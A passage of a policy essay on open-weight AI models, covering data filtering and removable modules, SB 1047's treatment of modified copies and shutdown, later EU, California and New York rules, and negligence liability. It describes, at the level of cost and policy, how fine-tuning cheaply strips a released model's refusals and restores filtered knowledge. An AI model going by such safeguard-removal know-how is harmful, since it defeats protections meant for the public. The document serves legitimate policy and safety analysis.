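O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. Scientific knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to learn them. A propensity, such as a tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests, does not depend on precise facts. This may explain why filtering out toxic text has not made models reliably harder to turn toxic again.

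Much of the biology that worries governments is knowledge that developers can filter out of training data. Skill at cyberattacks is harder to isolate because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Finding software flaws to repair them is nearly the same work as finding them to exploit them. If a developer removed every text that explains how programs fail, the model would probably become a poor programmer, and few people would want it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that overlap so closely with useful ones.

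GLM-5.3, for example, wrote exploits for Firefox by working from public security fixes. Removing hacking manuals from its training data would still have left it with its general skill at reading and writing code, and the user could still have supplied the fixes.

Filtering therefore does the most to reduce the risk of one harm that SB 1047 listed, mass casualties from a biological weapon, and much less to reduce the risk of a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. It could still be very useful. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic argued that biology may strongly favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

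Filtering makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists. The stricter filter discarded 8 to 9 per cent of all documents, many of them harmless, and some of the knowledge used to make weapons is also used to make vaccines. A vaccine laboratory would therefore have good reason to prefer an unfiltered model.

### Modules that a publisher can remove

A newer method might let a developer serve that laboratory without giving the same knowledge to everyone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes adding small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. Whenever the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module changes, while the shared part changes only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and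 deleting the module removes it. A developer could keep the full model on its own servers for vetted customers and publish a version without the sensitive modules.

The researchers tested this on 800-million-parameter models that had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The method also produced five versions of the model from a single training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each.

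Modular training removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as a model given 85 per cent of the ordinary training, while the modular models matched one given 60 per cent. Both figures look high, partly because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowing English. The difference matters because filters for real training data will always miss some documents.

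Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed more of the unwanted subject as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use at the frontier. Larger models were also harder to retrain, but the test was lenient. The researchers gave every model the same half a million tokens of retraining text, which is a smaller share of a large model's original training text and about 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with far more text or computing could recover some of the lost ability, even from a filtered model.

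The cybersecurity result is also weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers trained that module on research papers and used ordinary code to train the shared part of the model. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, which is a poor measure of whether it could break into a computer. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap, and they don't know how the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot would affect the modules.

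Anthropic mentioned this research in its July statement as a possible way to make open models safer, but it also called guardrails "very difficult" to apply to open models and argued that testing should determine whether the models' risks can be reduced. Tse and colleagues also caution that researchers have demonstrated the modular method only at small scale.

### What a developer could truthfully claim

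A typical open-weight model today refuses many harmful requests as released, which will prevent some casual misuse. But its publisher could not truthfully claim that the refusals will last. A competent outsider can remove them cheaply with little loss of the model's ability, and altered copies will probably appear online.

A publisher that had filtered its training data well could claim more. It could name the tests of dangerous biological knowledge on which its model does no better than chance, and state how much hostile training the model withstood and who carried it out. It would also have to admit that a better attack might succeed sooner, and that the model can still use dangerous information a user provides. O'Brien and colleagues have the evidence for such a claim about their own small models. In 2025, they found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none explained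 precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the results.

A publisher has no comparable safeguard against the use of its model in cyberattacks. The best defence it could honestly offer would be that even a modified copy adds little to what attackers can already do. Supporting that claim would require testing the model's abilities.

No developer could truthfully promise permanent safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them difficult. A developer could try to estimate how much data, computing and expertise an attacker would need, but Tse and colleagues caution that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models than for closed ones.

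## Who answers for a copy that someone else has changed

No developer can promise that its safeguards will last, so whether it can release open weights depends heavily on how long the law holds it responsible for what other people make from its model. SB 1047's limit on that responsibility changed several times in 2024. The bill's final version divides responsibility between the original developer and the modifier, mainly by how much computing power the modifier used.

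### From every copy to a fixed amount of compute

Even Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered unlimited responsibility for modified copies the biggest problem with the April draft. A company that published weights might have been liable for an unrelated model that someone else later trained on top of them.

Wiener promised to fix this, telling a public meeting that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The bill's June text set the threshold for this at 25 per cent of the original training compute. The original developer had to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed it, which in effect meant disclosing how much compute it had used.

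*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out amendments that replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This changed little for a model just above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, since the fixed amount was 30 per cent of the original compute. The same amount was only 3 per cent for a model ten times as large, so responsibility would have passed to the modifier much sooner.

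The committee had doubts about the size of the threshold, which required the original developer to guarantee a model's safety even after someone else modified it using up to nearly a third of the original compute. It wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had also told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training text. The committee's remedy was to let the state revise the threshold from 2027, as people learned how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

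### The final definition

The text that the California Legislature passed in August listed four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had changed in a way unrelated to fine-tuning, for example by giving it access to tools;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- a copy combined with other software.

The original developer's safety duties extended to all four. A modifier became a developer in its own right only if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million at market prices for computing. The result then counted as a new covered model, and the modifier owed the same duties as a company that had trained one from scratch.

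The $10 million condition was added late. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it was meant to protect the open-source community permanently, because no agency could change the dollar figure. The state could still revise the compute figure.

Under the same amendments, when several people modified a model in turn, each modifier's work counted separately toward the threshold, so nobody would acquire duties by adding a small change to a model that others had already fine-tuned heavily. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from splitting a large run among themselves to avoid the rule. The bill was less clear about modifiers who weren't trying to avoid it but passed the threshold only in combination. Their model might have been too heavily modified to count as a derivative,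 even though no single modifier would have been its developer.

The fine-tuning clause also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning both stayed within 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A copy that someone had altered for $500 would then be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The bill's supporters clearly read it differently, since their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

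A court could perhaps have reached the intended result anyway. The developer's duties also concerned harms that the covered model itself "materially enabled", and the developer had to consider in its testing whether people could use the model to make dangerous modifications. If an attacker could not have made the altered copy without the published original, it may not matter whether the copy was a derivative. But a company facing a large penalty would surely have argued for the literal reading, and the bill was vetoed before any court had to decide.

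### When the original developer's contribution is small

The final bill also limited responsibility by cause, excluding harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gave the example of a safe model that a malicious person modifies until it is highly dangerous. If that person could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be liable. According to the supporters' summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

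This limit protects a developer whose model contributed little, but it does much less for one whose model already had the dangerous ability, with refusals as the only barrier. An attacker who removes the refusals for a few hundred dollars is using an ability that came from the original developer.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the original model never learned the relevant biology. An attacker who fine-tunes it on virology papers supplies the knowledge, while the developer supplied the general reading and reasoning skills that make the knowledge usable. A court might find that both contributed materially. Even so, the developer would have a much better argument than one that had relied on its model to refuse harmful requests, which gives developers who release weights a legal reason to filter their training data.

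The bill voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to other people in exchange for access to the developer's products. A developer who published weights therefore could not escape that liability by having everyone who downloaded them accept responsibility for what happened next. A licence could still forbid harmful modification, and a modifier who broke other laws could still be punished under them.

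### Shutting down only the copies one controls

The shutdown duty changed more than the definition of a derivative did. The April clause left unclear whose computers it covered. The June text specified those of the original developer and the operators of computing clusters, and it made an exception for models released under a standard licence that the parties had not negotiated. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was unnecessarily hard to interpret and still did not go far enough.

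The privacy committee replaced this with a simpler test of control, which the Legislature kept. Under the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, any covered model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives the developer controlled. The committee explained that a developer could build the off switch into the hardware that runs the model, so people who downloaded a model need not worry about a kill switch inside it. Supporters said that once a developer has released the weights, other people's copies are outside its control and it has no duty to shut them down.

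The bill did not define "controlled". The word clearly covers a model on the developer's own servers but not a copy downloaded by a stranger. It may or may not cover a copy that a cloud company runs under a negotiated contract with the developer.

Mowshowitz had always read the bill this way, and he thought the exception weakened it. He argued that an open model cannot be shut down, so it cannot meet the safety need behind the duty, and the bill excused it anyway. He is right that the exception applies where a shutdown would be hardest and perhaps most useful. But extending the duty to those copies would not have made them easier to stop. It could only have prevented their release, and the bill already separately banned releases that were too risky.

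The same limit applied to the other duties that required access to a running model. The developer had to secure only the derivatives it controlled against theft and misuse, and to report safety incidents only for the covered model and those derivatives. But the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not include the words "controlled by", so both covered derivatives no matter who controlled them. The final bill therefore resolved the critics' objection about shutdown but not their objection about harm.

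### What the limits mean in money

A rough calculation shows who would have crossed the line. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and costs $2 an hour, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a dollar buys about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Fine-tuning takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter for each token of training text. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens to attack their filtered biology models. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸, or about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

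| Fine-tuning run | Compute in FLOP | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens, at which OpenAI's customers might notice a change | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17 cents |
| 300 million tokens, as in the biology attack | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | about $250 |
| 100 billion tokens, perhaps to teach a neglected language | 6 × 10²² | about $83,000 |
| The most that $10 million buys | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| SB 1047's compute limit | 3 × 10²⁵ | about $42 million |

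These costs cover only chip time, not staff, data or failed attempts, and the largest models need many chips at once even for a short job. But even if the biology attack cost a hundred times the table's estimate, it would cost $25,000, or 0.25% of the dollar limit.

The price of computing also varies. Mowshowitz quotes an early 2024 estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, roughly half of what the assumptions here imply. At Clark's price, reaching the compute limit would cost $21 million. The compute limit is the one that matters at either price, because a modifier had to pass both limits and would pass the $10 million one first. The $10 million limit would start to protect modifiers only if computing became about four times cheaper than in the table.

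Hardly any modifier would come near the compute limit. To reach it with the 100-billion-parameter model, a modifier would have to train on about 50 trillion tokens, almost four times the leaked figure for GPT-4's entire original training. A university that adapts a model to a neglected language, or a hospital or start-up that fine-tunes one for its own work, would have no duties under the bill. Wiener's assurances to the open-source community were accurate on this point.

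The same threshold leaves the original developer responsible for nearly every malicious change, because removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute. Lowering it would not help much. In the table, the university's language project uses more than 300 times as much compute as the attack, so any threshold low enough to cover the attacker would also cover the university. Compute is a reasonable measure of how much work a modifier has done, but not of whether that work made the model more dangerous.

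### How later laws count a modification

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a modifier becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it does not have to document training that another company carried out.

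A limit set as a percentage of the original model's compute rises with the size of the model, unlike a fixed amount. A third of the estimated compute for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2.7 million at the prices above. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a third would cost more than $460 million, whereas SB 1047 would have made someone who modified that model responsible after spending $42 million. A $250 attack falls far below both limits, so for such an attack the two rules differ mainly in how they treat the original developer. SB 1047's list of derivatives would have extended the developer's duties to every copy modified below its limit, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

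California's SB 53, a narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025, has no such list either. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This counting rule is probably aimed at companies that build each model on their last one. But the law sets no minimum for fine-tuning, so on a strict reading, a start-up might become a frontier developer by spending $250 to modify someone else's model that already exceeds the threshold. The heaviest duties would still not apply to the start-up, because they cover only companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

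SB 53 kept part of SB 1047's approach to causation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

New York's legislature addressed distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model may inherit much of the old one's ability, but it contains none of the old one's weights, so it is not a copy in the ordinary sense. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. At the prices above, that buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the act's usual threshold of 10²⁶. The duties fell on the company that did the distilling, and only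 if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the clause is most useful as an example of how to cover models that share another model's ability but not its weights.

### Ending responsibility at the first change

The California Chamber of Commerce, a critic of SB 1047, argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because the developer could not foresee or block every use of its model. On this view, whoever changed a model would answer for the results of the change, while the original developer would remain responsible for the version it published.

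Exempting developers from responsibility for copies that others have changed would remove most of the deterrent to open release. It also matches the common intuition that blame belongs to the attacker who chose to do wrong, not the developer. But it would let a developer satisfy the law by releasing a model that refuses harmful requests, even if it knew that someone could remove those refusals in an afternoon. Mowshowitz considered such a rule very similar to having no rules for open models, because developers can easily add precautions that are trivial to undo.

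The modifier may also be hard to hold responsible, because they may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money. The threat of punishment may not deter them either. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, said at Wiener's public meeting that making an attack illegal does not stop a terrorist organisation that wants to use a powerful model to carry it out.

If any modification ended the developer's responsibility, a company could have a friendly partner make a token change and then disown the result. The June text had a similar gap because it exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that someone else own them. The committee pointed out that a developer could have copied its own model to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. A legislature could close such gaps by requiring a genuine change by an independent party, but it would again have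 to decide how large the change must be.

### Limiting responsibility to foreseeable changes

Another possibility is to hold the original developer responsible only for modifications it could have foreseen. This test suits the problem better than one based on compute, because it depends on the kind of change. If a modifier trained a model on secret weapons data or connected it to laboratory equipment in a way nobody had thought of, the developer would not answer for the result, however little compute the change took.

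The relief would be smaller for a publisher of open weights than it first appears. Removing refusals is probably the most predictable change that others make to an open model, so a developer could hardly tell a court that it had not expected it.

What is foreseeable also changes as research advances, and a jury would decide the question years after the release, knowing what had happened. A statute could reduce the uncertainty by naming the modifications a developer must anticipate, such as any fine-tuning on public data up to a stated budget. The developer could then test its model against such modifications before release and know where its responsibility stopped. A useful budget would have to be far lower than SB 1047's compute limit, since no developer can test $42 million worth of changes, and a determined attacker could still spend more than the budget.

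### Putting duties on hosts and fine-tuning services

A legislature could also regulate the companies that still have some control after a model is published. A site such as Hugging Face can find and remove an altered copy that the original developer may never hear about. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can look at the data those customers send. Tse and colleagues note that TC260, a Chinese national standards body, recommends that developers work more closely with open-source communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations.

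SB 1047 would have placed a duty of this kind on operators of large computing clusters, but only for customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. Operators would have had to identify those customers, ask about their business purpose, keep records of their internet addresses and be able to shut down the machines they used. The $250 attack in the table needs only 125 chip-hours, or 16 chips for a working day. A rule that covered it would require checks on almost everyone who rents a few chips, and would still miss anyone who owns their chips.

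Duties on hosts have a similar limit. Removing an altered model from the main public sites would make it harder for unskilled people to find, but it would not stop a skilled attacker from altering a model in private, or a site in another country from ignoring a removal order.

### California's labelling law and what is "technically feasible"

California has begun to place duties on both licensees and hosts, though for a much smaller risk than mass casualties. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies to embed a hidden label in the images, video and audio their AI systems produce, so that people can check where the material came from. The original act covered systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that minimum as soon as Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures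 Laws* (2026). The law now applies, with limited exemptions, to anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California.

Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces the act's original rule for systems that someone else changes. A provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee to keep the labelling function, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee had disabled it. An early version of SB 1000 would have cut the deadline to 48 hours, according to a California Legislature analysis.

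GitHub, which hosts software code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design. Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how free-software licences work, and that the AI systems in question were not free software anyway.

By August the draft had become less strict for publishers. According to The Build, a software blog, the draft gave providers 72 hours, applied only to an "identifiable" licensee, and said providers need not monitor licensees. The blog concluded that the clause would have almost no effect on a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence. This may be too confident, since a company that advertises a product built on the model is easy to identify. But the clause resembles SB 1047's shutdown clause in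 that the publisher has to act only on what it knows and can control.

The labelling duty itself has a looser qualifier, requiring providers to embed the label "to the extent technically feasible". Tse and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open model can remove its labelling by changing either the weights or how the program produces its output. The August draft nevertheless required a label that was "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and dropped an earlier feasibility exception specific to those words. The Build said the draft could mean either that the general feasibility exception excuses open models from the requirement altogether, or that publishing them in California is illegal because no label in an open model can be that durable.

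A court would probably look for something in between, such as a duty to ship the model with labelling switched on and working. That would be sensible, but publishers cannot be sure of it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer weights for download may also no longer "knowingly" provide a system that fails to label its output. The Build expects these sites to protect themselves with automatic filters, by blocking Californian users, or by demanding a declaration from everyone who uploads a model, because checking each model would cost too much.

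## What reasonable care requires of someone who publishes weights

SB 1047's final definition of a derivative left the original developer responsible for nearly every harmful copy of its model, so the developer's legal risk depended heavily on how much care the bill required. In August 2024 the Legislature changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a term from negligence law, under which people must pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Negligence law does not require a safeguard that nobody can build, but a court can consider whether releasing the weights without one was careless.

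### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Under the June text, the easiest route to release depended on whether the model lacked a hazardous capability. Reasonable care is instead a standard for the developer's conduct. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm, so the amendment emphasised testing and reducing risk. A developer that tested well and still missed a danger would have had a defence.

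The practical difference may have been small, since the June text already said that an assurance need not be certain. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z called the August amendments "window dressing", according to SC Media. Another critic in the same article asked who would evaluate a developer's care. Under the bill, a court would have done so if the Attorney General sued.

The text that the California Legislature finally passed had no special route for models without a hazardous capability. Before releasing any covered model, the developer had to:

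- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it listed;
- record its tests in enough detail for other people to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against such harm from the model and its derivatives;
- take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace such harm to the model.

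A publisher could probably have met the safeguard duty by installing the best safeguards available for open weights. The greater obstacle was a separate clause in California's SB 1047 that prohibited release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act, but the governor's changes removed it. California's clause did not mention care, so on a literal reading, a developer that had taken every sensible precaution could still have violated it if too much risk remained. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives a company little guidance on whether it may publish.

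The bill listed four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of them concerned the benefits of release. The list was not exhaustive, so a court might have weighed the benefits anyway, as judges usually do when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. But Lee was still right to doubt whether a developer could cite those benefits in its defence.

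### Which harms counted

By August the definition of critical harm was narrower than the critics' examples suggested. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it, and only if it hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The polished email in Dean Ball's example would not have qualified.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin said the bill would still cover harm from a model that pieced together obscure virology papers to help release a bioweapon, because an ordinary person could not do that. The other source could not be a covered model or a derivative of one, so a publisher could not defend itself by citing a rival's equally dangerous covered model, but it could have cited a model below the compute threshold. This exception could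 have grown considerably as small models became more capable.

The exception applied only to information, so it would not have protected a developer whose model carried out an attack itself. That developer could have argued only that its model had not "materially enabled" the harm, a term the bill did not define.

### When the Attorney General could sue

The final bill limited fines to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the fine for a first violation could not exceed $10 million, but the bill did not cap damages, which could include punitive damages.

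A court could also issue an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin noted that California courts already grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury. Publishing a dangerous model might well qualify, since nobody can recall the weights, but the Attorney General would have had to act in time. The bill gave developers up to 30 days after release to submit their statement of compliance, which contained their assessment of the model's risks. By then, an injunction against an open model might have been useless. The Attorney General could demand the full safety plan earlier, but the developer wrote that plan before training the model and so before knowing what it could do.

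### How negligence law treats a crime by someone else

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), AI developers already owe this duty under American law to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Giving a model away does not remove the duty. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi traces the belief that it does to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits.

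An attacker who uses a model to shut down a water system is plainly to blame, but the model's developer may be liable too. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's misuse only if that misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies and researchers have publicly warned of serious misuse, which makes it hard for a developer to claim it could not have foreseen any.

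Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a Florida Supreme Court ruling that anyone who possesses anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill. The comparison with open weights is imperfect because a laboratory has no good reason to hand out anthrax, whereas a publisher hands out a model that most people will use for ordinary work.

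In ordinary commerce, however, courts have often found no duty. They have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers hold a driving licence, and some have protected gun manufacturers from suits over shootings. A judge who finds no duty can end the case before it reaches a jury. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could differ over AI developers as much as they have over gun makers.

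Causation is especially hard to prove when safeguards can be removed, because the victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the careless part of the publisher's conduct. A publisher that carelessly omitted refusal training can reply that the attacker would have removed the refusals anyway for a few hundred dollars. That reply fails if the careless act was publishing the weights, so victims' lawyers have a good reason to challenge the release itself. The publisher's best answer is then that the attacker could have used another model.

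Victims may also struggle to prove which model an attacker used, because a model running on the attacker's own computer sends no records to its developer. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often accept weaker evidence of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed causation to be inferred where an act was negligent because it made a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened.

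### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will misuse a new model and cause $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the harm, or $10 million. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, account checks and filters reduce the expected loss to $1 million. If it publishes the weights with refusals built in, most serious attackers remove the refusals, and the expected loss falls only to $9 million.

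| What the developer does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights without safeguards | $10 million |
| Publishes the weights with a removable safeguard | $9 million |
| Keeps the weights and sells access with safeguards | $1 million |

Courts often explain carelessness with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The removable safeguard prevents $1 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be careless if adding it cost $200,000. Account checks would prevent much more harm, but the publisher cannot impose them on people who run their own copies, so a court would not blame it for their absence.

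The publisher could, however, have kept the weights private, which would have reduced the expected loss by a further $8 million. The cost of that precaution is what people lose by only being able to buy access to the model. If publication is worth $20 million more to society than paid access, the publisher acted reasonably even though anyone could remove its safeguard, but if it is worth only $3 million more, the release was careless.

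The comparison also changes if attackers have alternatives. If they would have caused three-quarters of the harm anyway with models that were already public, publication has to be worth only $2 million more than paid access.

Negligence can take into account benefits to other people, which Ramakrishnan regards as a major advantage over stricter rules. He suggests that once models with powerful hacking abilities are widespread, publishing another might often be desirable, because it could help defenders more than attackers. A rule that ignored those benefits would discourage such a release.

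But nobody can measure the 1 in 1,000 chance. If the real chance is 1 in 100, publication has to be worth $80 million more than paid access, and if it is 1 in 10,000, only $800,000 more. Tests can show what the model can do, but not how many people will try to use it for an attack or whether they will succeed.

A developer's calculation can also differ from the court's. Suppose publishing the weights is worth $20 million more than selling access, but the developer receives only $3 million of that and users receive the rest. If the developer expects a jury to find it liable half the time whichever way it releases the model, publishing adds $4 million to its expected damages. It will probably keep the weights private, even though publishing them would have been reasonable.

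A start-up worth $500 million faces much less pressure, because it cannot pay more than it has. Even if juries always blamed it, publishing would add only $400,000 to its expected damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability gives a company no incentive to avoid harm beyond what it could pay for. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore deter a rich company such as Meta more than a small one with an equally dangerous model.

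### Whether the duty already existed

SB 1047's supporters said in their summary that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill only clarified that duty. If so, Meta had published its Llama models under the same general duty, so it is hard to argue that requiring reasonable care is in itself a de facto ban on releasing weights.

The supporters were more accurate about the standard than about its enforcement. An ordinary negligence suit requires an injured person willing to sue, and most such suits settle. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction before anybody was hurt, and developers would have had to pay for annual outside audits. The duty itself was also less certain than the summary implied. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, and a state court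 could still have decided that publishers owed no duty to crime victims.

The bill left existing remedies in place, so complying with it would not have protected a developer from other lawsuits. Even if the Attorney General had been satisfied, a victim might still have sued the developer and won before a jury.

Andrew Ng's worry about juries applies to both kinds of case. In the example, jurors would have to accept, knowing the disaster had happened, that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss had been worth taking. A developer with careful records of its tests would have a better chance of persuading them.

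Those records could also hurt the developer, because a company that discovers a danger and publishes the weights anyway looks worse than one that never checked. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulation that applies before release. SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by making the assessment compulsory.

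Critics are also right that publishers of open weights have few established customs to follow. Courts treat a departure from industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness, but the leading closed developers rely on monitoring and account checks, which a publisher cannot use. The bill compared a developer's safety plan with those of "developers of comparably powerful models", but left unclear whether a publisher's peers were all such developers or only those that also released weights. A publisher might look careless whatever it did if compared with closed developers, or careful while doing very little if compared only with other publishers.

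Customs may develop from voluntary standards such as the one Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. Other industries could also provide examples. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) looks at nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and highlights aviation's rigorous third-party checks. Such checks would suit open models too, but they would have to happen before release.

Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose models have so many possible misuses that developers can neither foresee them all nor easily insure against them. He cites a 2012 case in which the California Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for other companies' defective products, partly because component makers probably could not insure against such unknown hazards. A publisher could argue that its model is also a component. That argument would help more if the danger came from what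 someone else had built around the model than if the model could already explain how to make a weapon.

A company that gives its weights away can't recover the cost of insurance from the people who download them or charge risky users more, as a company that sells access can.

Some in the industry would avoid these problems by placing all liability on whoever builds or misuses a particular application. Ng has argued for liability at that level, but Ramakrishnan says it is indefensible to claim that developers should never answer for misuse. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open-weight models, proposes holding each party responsible for its own choices. Users would answer for deliberate misuse and product builders for how they deployed the model, but the original developer would still answer for training and releasing it.

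### Liability without carelessness

Other writers think negligence is too lenient. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk can remain even if everybody takes reasonable care. The law makes blasters pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, a rule known as strict liability.

If that rule applied in the example, the benefits to users would no longer help the publisher in court. A solvent company would publish only if it expected to gain at least $8 million more from publishing than from selling access. The rule would be much closer to a ban than reasonable care is, at least for models that could do great harm. Ramakrishnan thinks courts are unlikely to go this far, because they have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell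 or distribute them.

Product liability lies somewhere between the two. It lets people sue over injuries from defective products, in some cases without proving carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that the chatbots in a suit against Character Technologies were products. Product liability covers only commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably applies to a company that gives a model away to promote its other business, but almost certainly not to a publisher with no commercial motive. Both would still owe a duty of reasonable care.

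The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product-liability principles. Victims might then no longer have to argue state by state that AI is a product. But a court would still have to decide when a removable safeguard makes a model defective. Ramakrishnan notes that one common test for defective design, which weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, is close to negligence. Under that test, the parties would probably still argue over whether the developer should have kept the weights private.

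The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove fault. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research has a good claim to this exclusion, while a company that publishes one to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker one. A licence that restricts use of the weights could weaken the company's claim further.

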